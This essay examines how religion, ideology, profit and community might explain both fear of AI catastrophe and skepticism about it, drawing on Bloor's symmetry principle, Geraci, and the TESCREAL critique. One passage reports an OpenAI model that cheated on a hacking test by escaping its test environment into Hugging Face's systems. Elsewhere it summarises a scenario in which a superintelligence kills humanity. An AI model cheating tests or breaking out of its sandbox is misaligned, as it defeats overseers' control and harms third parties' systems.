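# Explaining AI Risk Concern and AI Risk Skepticism by the Same Kinds of Causes

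## What does it mean to explain both sides by the same causes?

Some critics call people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity a sect, and some of the fearful say that people who don't share their fear are paid not to worry. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, tells the history of the AI safety community under headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute devoted to the danger. Alexander (2026), who is worried about AI, makes the matching charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Three computer scientists shared the Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and two of them now warn of catastrophe. Alexander adds in brackets that the third, Yann LeCun, "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried".

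The two sides disagree about where current AI is heading. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can now also write software and carry out long tasks on their own. Many people at these companies expect the models to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They usually expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI good enough at AI research builds a better AI, which then builds a better one still. The fear is that nobody knows how to make such a system's goals match human interests (researchers call this the alignment problem), and that people could not stop a system with the wrong goals once it became much more capable than they are.

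In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a well-known story of how this might go. Pinker (2026) quotes the bleaker of its endings in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In that ending, a superintelligent AI delivers cures for most diseases and ends poverty, then finds people in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in 2030. The group is still revising its dates. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that, in November 2026, the group expected an AI able to match a laboratory's human researchers sometime in 2027.

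Such warnings are not new. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball points back to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The subject reached front pages when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within a week, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were calling for slower development, and many commentators were explaining why.

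### Who believes what

AI risk concern is the belief that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. AI risk skepticism is the belief that this danger is negligible, badly defined, easy to manage or not worth prioritizing.

"Substantial" has no agreed threshold, and the published estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Alexander, an essayist and co-author of *AI 2027*, has given figures between one in five and one in three without a date. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg quotes, says maybe 20% within a year, but his figure also counts wars and other collateral damage that would end normal life. Concern extends beyond a few enthusiasts. Alexander cites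 a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

Skeptics reach their conclusion in at least three ways. Capability skeptics doubt that anyone will build AI able to threaten humanity soon, or at all. The computer scientist Cal Newport, for example, says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible, that larger language models will not lead to one, and that recursive self-improvement is a futurist trope from the 1960s.

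Industry optimists expect very powerful AI, think it will go well and want it built fast. The activists among them are called "accelerationists". Their most prominent voice in 2026 is Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most advanced AI runs on. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports a television interview in which Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. He did not extend that claim beyond 2030. Two weeks later Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, presented him as the chief opponent of the doomsayers.

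Critics who focus on present harms think talk of extinction distracts from damage AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance or lost work. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, lists data centers and AI in warfare among these harms. She finds it suspicious that executives began talking about apocalypse just as public opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing.

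People concerned about AI risk also disagree among themselves, mostly about what to do. Concerned insiders, such as Hubinger, think the technology may kill everyone but work at a company that builds it, hoping to make it safe. Other experts warn about the risk from outside the companies. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, one of the two worried Turing laureates, who resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely and told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Ban campaigners want governments to forbid superintelligence outright. Andrea Miotti has called for an international treaty banning it, policed partly with satellite images of large data centers.

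Even six groups are too few. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, attacks Miotti's treaty in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* and seems to be a capability skeptic, yet he grants that AI systems may well improve themselves. He denies that they can improve without limit (a better browser still cannot fetch a page before someone asks for it) and that computers have any goals except those people give them. Kaplan also wants the government to set standards for powerful systems and to test and approve them. Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale but wants someone to intervene in the laboratories that pursue it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* sets aside the question of extinction and objects to private companies having such power because the other possible catastrophes are bad enough.

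*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) is the fullest treatment of the problem, though it covers a narrower split, between researchers of present harms ("Ethics") and researchers of uncontrollable AI ("Alignment"). Bristow and colleagues find that the stereotypes of the two groups overlap, that each group disagrees internally, and that both want stronger regulation and distrust technology companies. People differ over whether intelligence is measurable, whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether the companies' power is undemocratic and whether anyone can still steer the technology, and a person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the rest. Bristow and colleagues do think that one disagreement, over how likely AI is to escape human control, helps explain many of the others. Concern and skepticism are opposing answers to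 that question, so the two words are useful for describing what someone thinks about it, but not for sorting people into two kinds.

Huang and Lennard both reject talk of doomsday. Chip sales might help explain Huang's view, but not that of Lennard, who writes against the data centers that the chips go into. Anyone who proposes a cause of AI risk skepticism therefore has to say which skeptics it applies to.

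### Reasons, causes and the symmetry rule

A reason is a consideration that a person offers in support of a belief, while a cause is something that helped produce the belief, so that without it the person would probably believe something else. Coxon's stated reason for alarm is that two companies are racing toward self-improving superintelligence. The causes of his alarm could include what he saw in three years of work on training large models, his colleagues' opinions, or a tendency to take warnings seriously. Readers can't tell from his resignation note which of these contributed to his alarm.

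Evidence can cause a belief. When someone looks out of the window and sees rain, the rain is both the cause of their belief that it is raining and their reason for it. So a causal account of a belief need not be unflattering. It is a debunking explanation only when someone offers it to show that the belief is unfounded, and whether it can ever show that is a separate question.

But evidence alone rarely explains a disagreement, because both sides often have the same evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave one of its models a hacking test with the model's safeguards off. To cheat on the test, the model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. News reports said the model had gone rogue. Kaplan took the episode as further proof that AI has no goals of its own, since the model finished its assigned task and reported the results.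 Newport saw it as negligence by people captivated by the idea of superintelligence. Something besides the incident must account for these different readings, whether it is respectable, such as technical training, or less so.

One kind of cause also doesn't rule out another. *The Sociology of Science for Non-Sociologists* gives the example of shootings: the person who pulls the trigger is the near cause of a death, the wide distribution of guns is a distant one, and a complete account would study both. Similarly, a grant may bring a student into AI safety research, where she meets the arguments that convince her. The grant and the arguments are both causes of her belief, so finding the grant doesn't show that the arguments had no effect.

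The rule for comparing the two sides comes from the sociology of science. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), David Bloor set out four requirements for the study of knowledge, which are reproduced in the slides of the university course *SOCI 325*. Sociologists should look for the causes of belief, both social and otherwise, and should study true and false beliefs, rational and irrational ones. Their explanations should be symmetrical: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs." They should also apply this approach to their own beliefs. Bloor objected to a "sociology of error", in which outside influences explain mistakes while true beliefs need no explanation beyond their truth. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), he said symmetry means being equally curious about true and false beliefs, not treating them as equally valid, and he rejected the reading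 that evidence has no influence on scientists.

Under this rule, researchers can study why some people think AI will kill everyone and others do not, even before anyone knows who is right. The rule requires them to look for the same types of cause on both sides, but they may well find that profit, for example, strongly influences one side and hardly affects the other.

### The usual asymmetry

Few participants in the dispute explain both sides by the same causes. They commonly credit their own view to the evidence and the opposing view to psychology or interest. Huang, for example, regards safety as an engineering matter and calls the dire warnings unscientific. It makes no sense to him that these particular people would issue them, so he concludes that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he says he does not know what the motives are. He does not mention, as Hong does, that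 demand for AI has made his own company, Nvidia, the most valuable in the world.

Other skeptics do name a motive. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reads insiders' warnings as a claim that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Newport considers money as a motive, mentioning OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public, but concludes from conversations with people close to the companies that futurist ideas are the stronger influence. He writes of "true believers" and an "AI messiah". He gives only technical grounds for his own opinion. Ball combines the two explanations, saying that the industry cultivated a myth about its own genius and now seems to believe it.

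Bristow and colleagues collected the charges that two stereotyped groups in the AI debate make against each other. Researchers who study AI's present harms have called people worried about extinction homogeneous, elitist, compromised by conflicts of interest and driven by a suspect ideology. People worried about uncontrollable AI have in turn dismissed their critics' arguments as really being about status, or as politically one-sided "pet issues".

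Alexander does better than most when he defends his own side. He notes that academics with no company to promote are also worried, and that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was debating the danger in 2013, before he had a job in technology. Both are proper tests of whether money causes concern, but Alexander applies neither in his aside about LeCun. He does not ask there whether LeCun was already calm before he had a company to run. Wennerberg is a rarer case, an onlooker who finds the worried community odd but assumes its members mean what they say, and who declines to judge whether they are right.

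These explanations also contradict one another more often than the people who offer them notice. Someone who warns of doom to sell a product need not believe the warning, while a true believer would give it even with nothing to sell. Huang thinks the companies want relief from existing laws, but Alexander says the most popular story among cynics is that they want new laws that only large companies could satisfy. Since people can cite the same warning as proof of opposite motives, the warning alone isn't evidence for either.

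### What would count as applying a cause to both sides

To explain both camps fairly rather than insult them, an investigator has to look for the same cause in each, with the same standard of proof, and then look for people who have the cause without the belief. The chapter on shootings also has an example of this. Switzerland has many guns and few murders, so guns alone cannot explain murder rates. Similarly, Amodei and LeCun both run AI companies, but only Amodei is alarmed, so running an AI company does not determine what a person thinks of the danger, though it may still influence it. A fortune made after someone formed a belief also cannot have caused that belief, though it may help sustain it.

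Eight kinds of cause recur in the dispute, and each could explain views on either side. One involves effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good and that supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. Another involves AI winters, periods when funding for AI research and confidence in it fell after promises went unmet.

| Kind of cause | What to look for among the concerned | What to look for among skeptics |
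|---|---|---|
| Religion | Expectation of an imminent end, with prophets and a saved remnant | Expectation of an imminent paradise, or faith that progress will provide |
| Ideology | Commitment to effective altruism or to the far future | Commitment to free markets, national supremacy or the critique of capitalism |
| Career and profit | Sales, helpful regulation, jobs in safety research | Sales, freedom from regulation, a reputation tied to rival methods or rival problems |
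| Past disappointment | Having underrated AI before and been surprised | Having lived through an AI winter |
| Funding | Donors who share the fear and pay for research and campaigns | Companies, investors or foundations that pay for the opposite message |
| Bias | Vivid stories of disaster that crowd out duller outcomes | The habit of expecting next year to resemble this one |
| Politics | Party, and distrust of companies or of technology | Party, and distrust of regulators or of technology companies' claims |
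| Community | Friends and colleagues who treat doubt as irresponsible | Friends and colleagues who treat alarm as ridiculous |

Career and profit cover what a person stands to gain, while funding covers the money behind institutions. That money can spread a belief even if everyone who holds it is sincere. Evidence belongs in both columns of every row. An investigator still has to ask what an AI winter showed about AI after finding that a skeptic lived through it, and what a worried researcher's friends know after finding that they are worried too.

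## Are AI doom and AI optimism secular religions?

Critics who call AI doom a religion draw on Geraci (2008), who was writing about AI optimists. In *Apocalyptic AI*, he compared early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world with popular science books on robots and AI. He found that writers in both groups feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive new bodies so that they can live in it. The AI writers, chiefly the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, hoped to copy human minds into machines. These minds would learn faster than any brain and would never have to die, because software can be copied endlessly.

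Geraci (2010) developed the comparison further in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. In the ancient texts, God guarantees that the new world will come. Moravec and Kurzweil gave that role to evolution, which in their view continues through technology. Kurzweil proposed a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially, so that machines must soon overtake people, a moment he calls the singularity. Afterwards, minds with enough computing power would resurrect the dead by simulating them. Human extinction is not among Geraci's three elements, and Moravec was optimistic about safety because he thought antisocial software would sell poorly and companies would soon stop making it.

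Geraci turned to Japan to show that religion shapes such hopes as well as resembling them. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers, and Shinto priests often held rituals when the first industrial robots arrived in factories. Because robots fit into existing religious beliefs there, Geraci concludes that the Western story of escape from the body is only one of several that people could tell. Comparing people with different religious backgrounds provides the right kind of evidence, but Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion, and Geraci himself says that the research needs considerably more data.

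Geraci's other evidence is about how far the books had spread. In a survey he ran, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one. At Carnegie Mellon University's robotics institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed the claims. He thought the predictions' influence mattered whether or not they were true, and he did not try to show that they were false.

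### From paradise to doom

Writers who apply this idea to fear of AI rely on the broader notion of millenarianism, the expectation that catastrophe, salvation or both will soon transform the whole world. They see four resemblances between millenarian movements and fear of AI: believers expect a change that will come soon and leave nothing as it was, think only a few people understand what is coming, predict either salvation or destruction, and explain away each predicted date that passes without the change.

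Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, gives the most detailed comparison between the AI story and a millenarian one, matching them in six stages. In the AI version, the flawed world is one of imperfect bodies and limited minds, and the prophecy is that AI will free us from them. The time of trials comes when people lose their jobs, followed by a crisis in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals threatens humanity's survival. The rescue comes when researchers solve the alignment problem, and the utopia is an age of abundance. Thelot also compares the superintelligence to the Antichrist, because it deceives people by seeming kind.

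Imminence and totality fit. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, nearly everyone is dead by 2030. The idea of an elect fits less well. Schwarz, in *Conjuring the End*, argues that people who could credibly claim secret knowledge of humanity's future have long gained political power from it. People worried about AI think they see something that most people miss, but they publish their arguments and don't expect their understanding to save them. Yudkowsky believes that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die, including him. Thelot finds an elect only among people who could afford to upload their minds or leave the planet, and those are optimists' hopes.

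Many people who worry about AI do think it could bring either salvation or destruction. Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky, says in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* that many safety advocates expect AI to be able either to kill everyone or to make people immortal and free of scarcity. But the destruction they fear differs from a religious apocalypse. Moynihan says in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, since the good get their reward and history turns out to have had a purpose. Extinction would end that order, because the universe would go on without the only creatures who cared about good and evil.

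Critics also cite Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from the rationalist web forum LessWrong. A user called Roko imagined a future AI that tortures simulated copies of everyone who failed to help create it. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) likens this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible loss from unbelief is infinite. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calls it "AI hell". The Basilisk does resemble these religious ideas, but it punishes people for not building AI, while people who fear AI want others to stop building it. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, banned discussion of the idea there.

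Thelot's six stages have a related problem, because they combine the beliefs of different people. The imperfect body, the promise and much of the utopia come from optimists, while the threat to survival comes from people who worry about AI. Some people believe the whole story, but someone who thinks only that companies are about to build something they cannot control believes just one of the stages.

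### One faith with two factions

Other writers apply the religious explanation to both the people worried about AI and the accelerationists. The philosopher Émile Torres, who co-authored the TESCREAL critique of the ideologies behind AI, told Religion News Service that their dispute is a "clash of eschatologies" (doctrines about the final destiny of humanity). Torres thinks both factions want to colonize space and build a civilization across many galaxies, and that they differ mainly over whether society is ready for superintelligence. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, likewise compares the two groups to "sects or denominations".

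On this reading, the accelerationists' main scripture is a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has himself called people worried about AI an "apocalypse cult". In *Beginning the intelligence age*, published in The Immanent Frame, the scholar of religion Suzanne van Geuns hears "a creedal note" in the manifesto. Andreessen repeatedly writes "we believe" and twice declares a belief in evolution. Van Geuns finds the same message, in a different tone, in essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which is that humanity has just entered a new stage of its history or is about to. Schwarz calls the manifesto a "meta-religion" with the trimmings of a biblical story, and adds that it promises to turn people into "technological supermen" and lists bureaucracy, socialism and ethics among the enemies of progress.

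The manifesto sounds like a creed, but political manifestos often say "we believe" too, and the phrase does not reveal how Andreessen came to his opinions. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, which is far short of the end of history. If so, he writes like a prophet but expects less change than many of the people he calls a cult. Brennan concedes that Andreessen resembles the rationalists ("The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran"), but thinks it dishonest to lump him in with them because of this difference.

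Torres's account treats both sides alike, as the symmetry rule requires, but a faith they share can't explain why only one side is frightened. At most it explains their shared expectation that AI will soon transform everything. Moynihan finds old precedents for the split. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly, while a later Christian movement, the Brethren of the Free Spirit, rejected moral rules in order to become godlike at once. People have divided in this way before, but the parallel doesn't explain what puts a given person on one side or the other.

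Schwarz also thinks the talk of doom and glory is ultimately about money, because investors gain when the public regards a company's product as nearly divine. She cites an "Apocalypse Ball" that Peter Thiel's investment firm held in October 2024, with an invitation addressed to both doomers and techno-utopians. If investors spread the story for profit, religious feeling might explain why audiences accept it but not why investors tell it.

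### Skeptics under the same description

Writers seldom explain capability skepticism in religious terms. In 2008 IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for electrical engineers, ran a special report on the singularity, and most of its contributors thought the event far off or impossible. Geraci takes the report as a sign that apocalyptic ideas had spread among engineers, but he does not ask whether anything in the doubters' religious background explained their doubt. Kurzweil offered a psychological explanation, saying that doubters imagine history as a straight line when it is really an exponential curve.

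A critic could easily describe AI skepticism as a secular religion too. Many religions teach that human beings have a special place in creation, and the critic might say that people who think no machine will ever match us still hold that doctrine without the God. Similarly, the assumption that the world will stay roughly as it is could be left over from trust in providence. Such a critic would also read a doctrine of the soul into Jerry Kaplan's statement that computers have no goals except those people give them, which would be unfair because Kaplan argues from how software works. The criticism would also be unfair to most of the Spectrum contributors, who agreed with Kurzweil that the brain is a computer and that a machine could in principle equal it.

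Whether capability skeptics count as religious depends largely on the definition. They don't count under the four marks of millenarianism, because they expect no imminent transformation. But Geraci also uses a wider definition from the historian of religions David Chidester, who defines religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Geraci applies this to transhumanists, who want technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. It applies equally to Kaplan, because he also has a view on how people differ from machines. This wider definition covers nearly everyone with an opinion about AI, so it cannot explain why some of them are afraid.

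Critics who focus on present harms have been called religious mainly because of their politics. Moynihan notes that conservatives make this charge against what they call "woke" politics. Van Geuns comes closest to applying it directly to these critics, in discussing Torres, whose objections to the industry overlap with theirs. Torres grew up an evangelical Christian, then took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", and now identifies as an "ardent apostate" from it. Van Geuns thinks the pull that moved Torres from conservative Christianity to apostasy is also at work in the manifestos Torres attacks. Torres also believes that any attempt to realize the technological utopia will end in human extinction, so if predicting extinction is a sign of religious thinking, Torres shows it too.

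Van Geuns uses "secular religion" to show scholars where people have placed their hopes for a better future, and calls the term "not a gotcha but a guidepost". She reads Torres as using the same phrase to arouse suspicion.

### Other alarms that people call religions

Resemblance to religion does little to separate true alarms from false ones. Moynihan points out that opponents of the climate movement call climate scientists fanatics. The comparison is easy to make, because climate scientists warn that time is short, that they understand something most people don't, and that humanity must change its ways or suffer. But the planet is warming. An accurate warning that a disaster is close and would affect everyone will usually sound apocalyptic because of what it describes.

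Thelot draws the opposite conclusion. Thelot says that because the AI apocalypse is "no different" from earlier ones, the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An astronomer who found a real asteroid heading for Earth would also announce a threat to human survival and call on experts to save us, and it would be a mistake to ignore the astronomer because the story was familiar.

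Thelot makes a better argument by citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. The failure of past predictions is a reason to doubt new ones. How strong a reason depends on how similar the predictions are, and most of those on the list come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. The list also could never include a correct prediction, because nobody would be left to record it. Climate scientists can answer this argument with a well-understood physical mechanism and decades of forecasts that others have checked against measured temperatures. People worried about AI have no such record for extinction itself, but they do have arguments about how control might fail and predictions that can be checked earlier, such as how quickly AI will improve. It is fair to judge them on both.

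Moynihan connects this to an older dispute between two German philosophers. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was only a secular form of the Christian expectation of the end, and so illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people came to believe in progress partly because the apocalypse repeatedly failed to come, which left them free to see history as their own work. In his view, the idea of progress had its own grounds, but people then stretched it to answer questions inherited from Christianity, such as what history is for.

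Moynihan, a visiting researcher at a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, thinks something similar has happened with extinction. The danger may be real, and old religious habits may still distort how people think about it. His example is the hope that a well-aligned AI will settle all of humanity's questions for good, which he compares to the Christian millennium. He admits that he stretched ideas in this way himself in a book on human extinction. This seems to me the most useful form of the religious explanation because it points to particular claims worth rechecking.

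### Evidence about the believers themselves

A resemblance between a religious story and a story about AI doesn't show why anyone believes the AI story. Researchers would need evidence about the believers, and the evidence to look for depends on the version of the religious explanation. If beliefs about AI replace a lost faith, people who grew up religious and then left should hold strong views about AI more often than people with similar technical training who grew up without religion. If the influence comes from Western culture in general, a person's own upbringing might hardly matter, and researchers would have to compare countries, as Geraci began to do.

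Torres's evangelical childhood came before both Torres's enthusiasm for transhumanism and later rejection of it, so it can't by itself explain either, even though this history at first seems to support the lost-faith version. Rationalists have surveyed their own community about family religion and about when the singularity will come, but without a comparison group of similar people outside the community, the answers can't show that upbringing made the difference.

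Epstein proposes a more specific cause, the fear of death. He describes Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who regards the Christian resurrection and the singularity as the same thing. Cannon sells health supplements and, when he and Epstein spoke, was 48, the age at which his father died of cancer. Fear of death could well draw someone to a technology they believe will end death, but it is much less clear why it would lead anyone to conclude that they and everyone they love will be dead within a few years.

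In *End of world beliefs are common*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues developed a questionnaire about the end of the world and tested it on members of the public who were Catholic, Protestant (in two groups), Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious. Nearly a third of the 1,409 American respondents thought the world would end in their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Respondents who believed that the end was near and that humans would cause it saw more danger in global risks, including technological ones, and favored more extreme action against them. Those who believed that God or other supernatural forces would cause it were less willing to support prevention.

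This counts against simply equating AI doom with religious prophecy. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence think humans will cause the disaster and can prevent it, so they resemble the first group of respondents. However, the survey can't show which belief came first. Someone who already sees great danger in technology will naturally think humans may end the world. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* also reports that respondents who expected the end to be a good thing tolerated more risk. That sounds like some accelerationists, but nobody has shown it is true of them.

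The remaining test is how people respond when a predicted date passes and nothing happens. The source usually cited is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter about a small group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, had predicted a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. When neither came, according to the book, the group believed more firmly than before and began to seek converts. But Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, finds that Martin recanted, her followers dispersed and their attempts to win converts stopped. According to *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion of the paper on a rationalist forum, Riecken had also posed as a spiritual authority within the group and later admitted that he had "precipitated" its climactic events. Kelly adds that later researchers who followed a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group through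 failed prophecies did not generally find the pattern described in the book either.

So even sects with a fixed date for the apocalypse often give up when it passes, and persistence after a failed forecast is a poor way to recognize a religion. The AI Futures Project keeps revising its dates, but a careful forecaster would do the same as evidence came in. To tell careful revision from explaining away a failed forecast, a researcher would have to record in advance how confident the forecasters were and what would change their minds, then see whether a miss made them less confident. None of the writers who call AI doom or AI optimism a religion reports having done this. The study would also have to include skeptics, because someone who says a machine will never do a certain task, then decides after one does it that the task never required intelligence, is also explaining away a failed prediction.

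## Do ideology critiques reach every camp?

In an ideology critique, the critic says that people hold a belief for political reasons they may not recognize, such as that it expresses their view of how society should work or helps some group keep its money or power. A factory owner might sincerely think that poor people are lazy, and a critic could still say the idea survives among owners because it excuses low wages. Proving that the owner is sincere wouldn't answer this critique, because the critic isn't accusing the owner of lying.

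Showing that a belief benefits someone is usually easy and proves little. A forecast of rain benefits umbrella sellers, but they didn't cause the forecast. The critic also has to show either that the benefit keeps the belief going, for example because people who profit from the belief pay to spread it, or that people's politics came first and led them to the belief.

### The TESCREAL argument

Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the best-known critique of this kind in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They asked why so many organizations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to do any intellectual task. They argue in the paper's abstract that engineers cannot properly test such an undefined system for safety, so it is odd that the field rarely questions the goal. They trace the goal to seven linked movements, whose initials spell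 TESCREAL.

Torres explains the list in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru. It starts with the transhumanists, who first organized as the Extropians in the early 1990s. Singularitarians are transhumanists who focus on the singularity, and cosmists also want to colonize space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to improve their thinking as much as possible, and effective altruists try to do the same with their morality. Longtermists also count the people who might live in the future. One estimate is 10<sup>58</sup> future people, compared with 1.3 billion people in poverty now, so on Torres's account longtermists judge actions almost entirely by their effects on the far future.

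Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL ideologies descend from eugenics through transhumanism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, explains that they divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton, and its supporters wanted some people to have more children and others to have none. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves because eugenicists developed it in the twentieth century. Globaia's digest of the paper names the biologist Julian Huxley of the British Eugenics Society as the link. Gebru and Torres also say that the old prejudices persist. They quote discriminatory statements by leading figures, point to those who support Charles Murray, whom they consider a scientific racist, and trace the community's preoccupation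 with IQ to the first eugenicists.

Their other evidence is that the movements share people and money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was an Extropian in the 1990s and helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Jaiswal, current and former billionaires including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements. Gebru adds that Musk and Thiel funded DeepMind, one of the first companies to pursue AGI, and that much of Anthropic's early money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later found to have committed an enormous fraud.

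Gebru also says the ideology suits billionaires because it makes saving humanity their task but doesn't require them to give up their fortunes or treat their workers better. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the argument to race, saying that the humanity in these plans leaves out Black and other marginalized people, and that the threat of apocalypse has only spurred the movement to build AGI first.

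The TESCREAL argument covers accelerationists as well as people worried about AI. Andreessen's Twitter profile once described him as a "TESCREAList", according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's view that accelerationists and effective altruists imagine "more or less identical" futures. But a shared ideology can't explain why only one side is worried about AI.

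### Guilt by descent, and by association

Bad ancestry doesn't make an idea false. Galton also worked out correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software. Gebru and Torres can reply that they don't rely on ancestry alone, since they say the discriminatory attitudes are still widespread. If they are right, people outside the movement have good reason to distrust its judgment about whom AI should benefit, but those attitudes aren't evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Bristow and colleagues report a similar answer from researchers inside and outside the safety community, who say that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who came up with that goal believe.

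In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects mainly that the label groups together people who disagree. Brennan grants that the label is useful to outsiders. A newcomer to Silicon Valley can notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. But Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Many effective altruists also worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

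According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone trying to build AGI holds these views. They say only that the ideologies drive the race. This is a reasonable defense of a historical claim about how AGI became a goal, but it means the bundle can't explain why any particular person is afraid.

Brennan also thinks the quarrel is mostly about facts. Torres says longtermists worry about AI because so many future lives are at stake. Gebru remembers someone arguing to her, more than ten years before the Truthdig conversation, that this makes even a minuscule chance of extinction outweigh everything else. Brennan replies that hardly anyone has reorganized their life around a one-in-a-billion chance, and that people who fear AI generally expect it soon. Both accounts could be true of different people. But anyone who accepts an estimate as high as Evan Hubinger's doesn't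 need longtermism to worry about AI, because the danger to the eight billion people alive now is reason enough.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses more on who uses the idea of superintelligence than on where it came from. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), he calls the prophecy "a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn about machines they are building present themselves as humanity's guardians, then ask for vast investment and little interference. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to warehouse workers who take orders from software, or to the low-paid people who view violent material so that AI can learn to filter it.

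He sometimes says that executives divert attention on purpose. That is an accusation about motives, and supporting it would require evidence of what they privately think. His remarks about safety teams are closer to an ideology critique, because they could be true even if nobody on those teams is lying. He says that many members sincerely believe in the danger, and that by publishing papers on human extinction they make ordinary regulation look trivial and give their employers moral cover.

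O'Sullivan's most detailed example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees who had joined to save humanity threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them all. Altman came back and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop their talk of superintelligence when it conflicts with profit. But the board's complaint was about Altman's candor, and even on O'Sullivan's reading, the episode shows that people may act against a belief for money, not that they came to hold the belief because of money.

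His claim that the story brings its tellers little regulation is also hard to reconcile with his own examples. He complains that the US executive order of 2023 put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models, but those are the companies he accuses of using the story to escape oversight. He also says that human-level AI has stayed five to 20 years away for decades, which is close enough to attract money and far enough off to postpone accountability. That describes many old forecasts well, but not the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, which everyone will soon be able to check.

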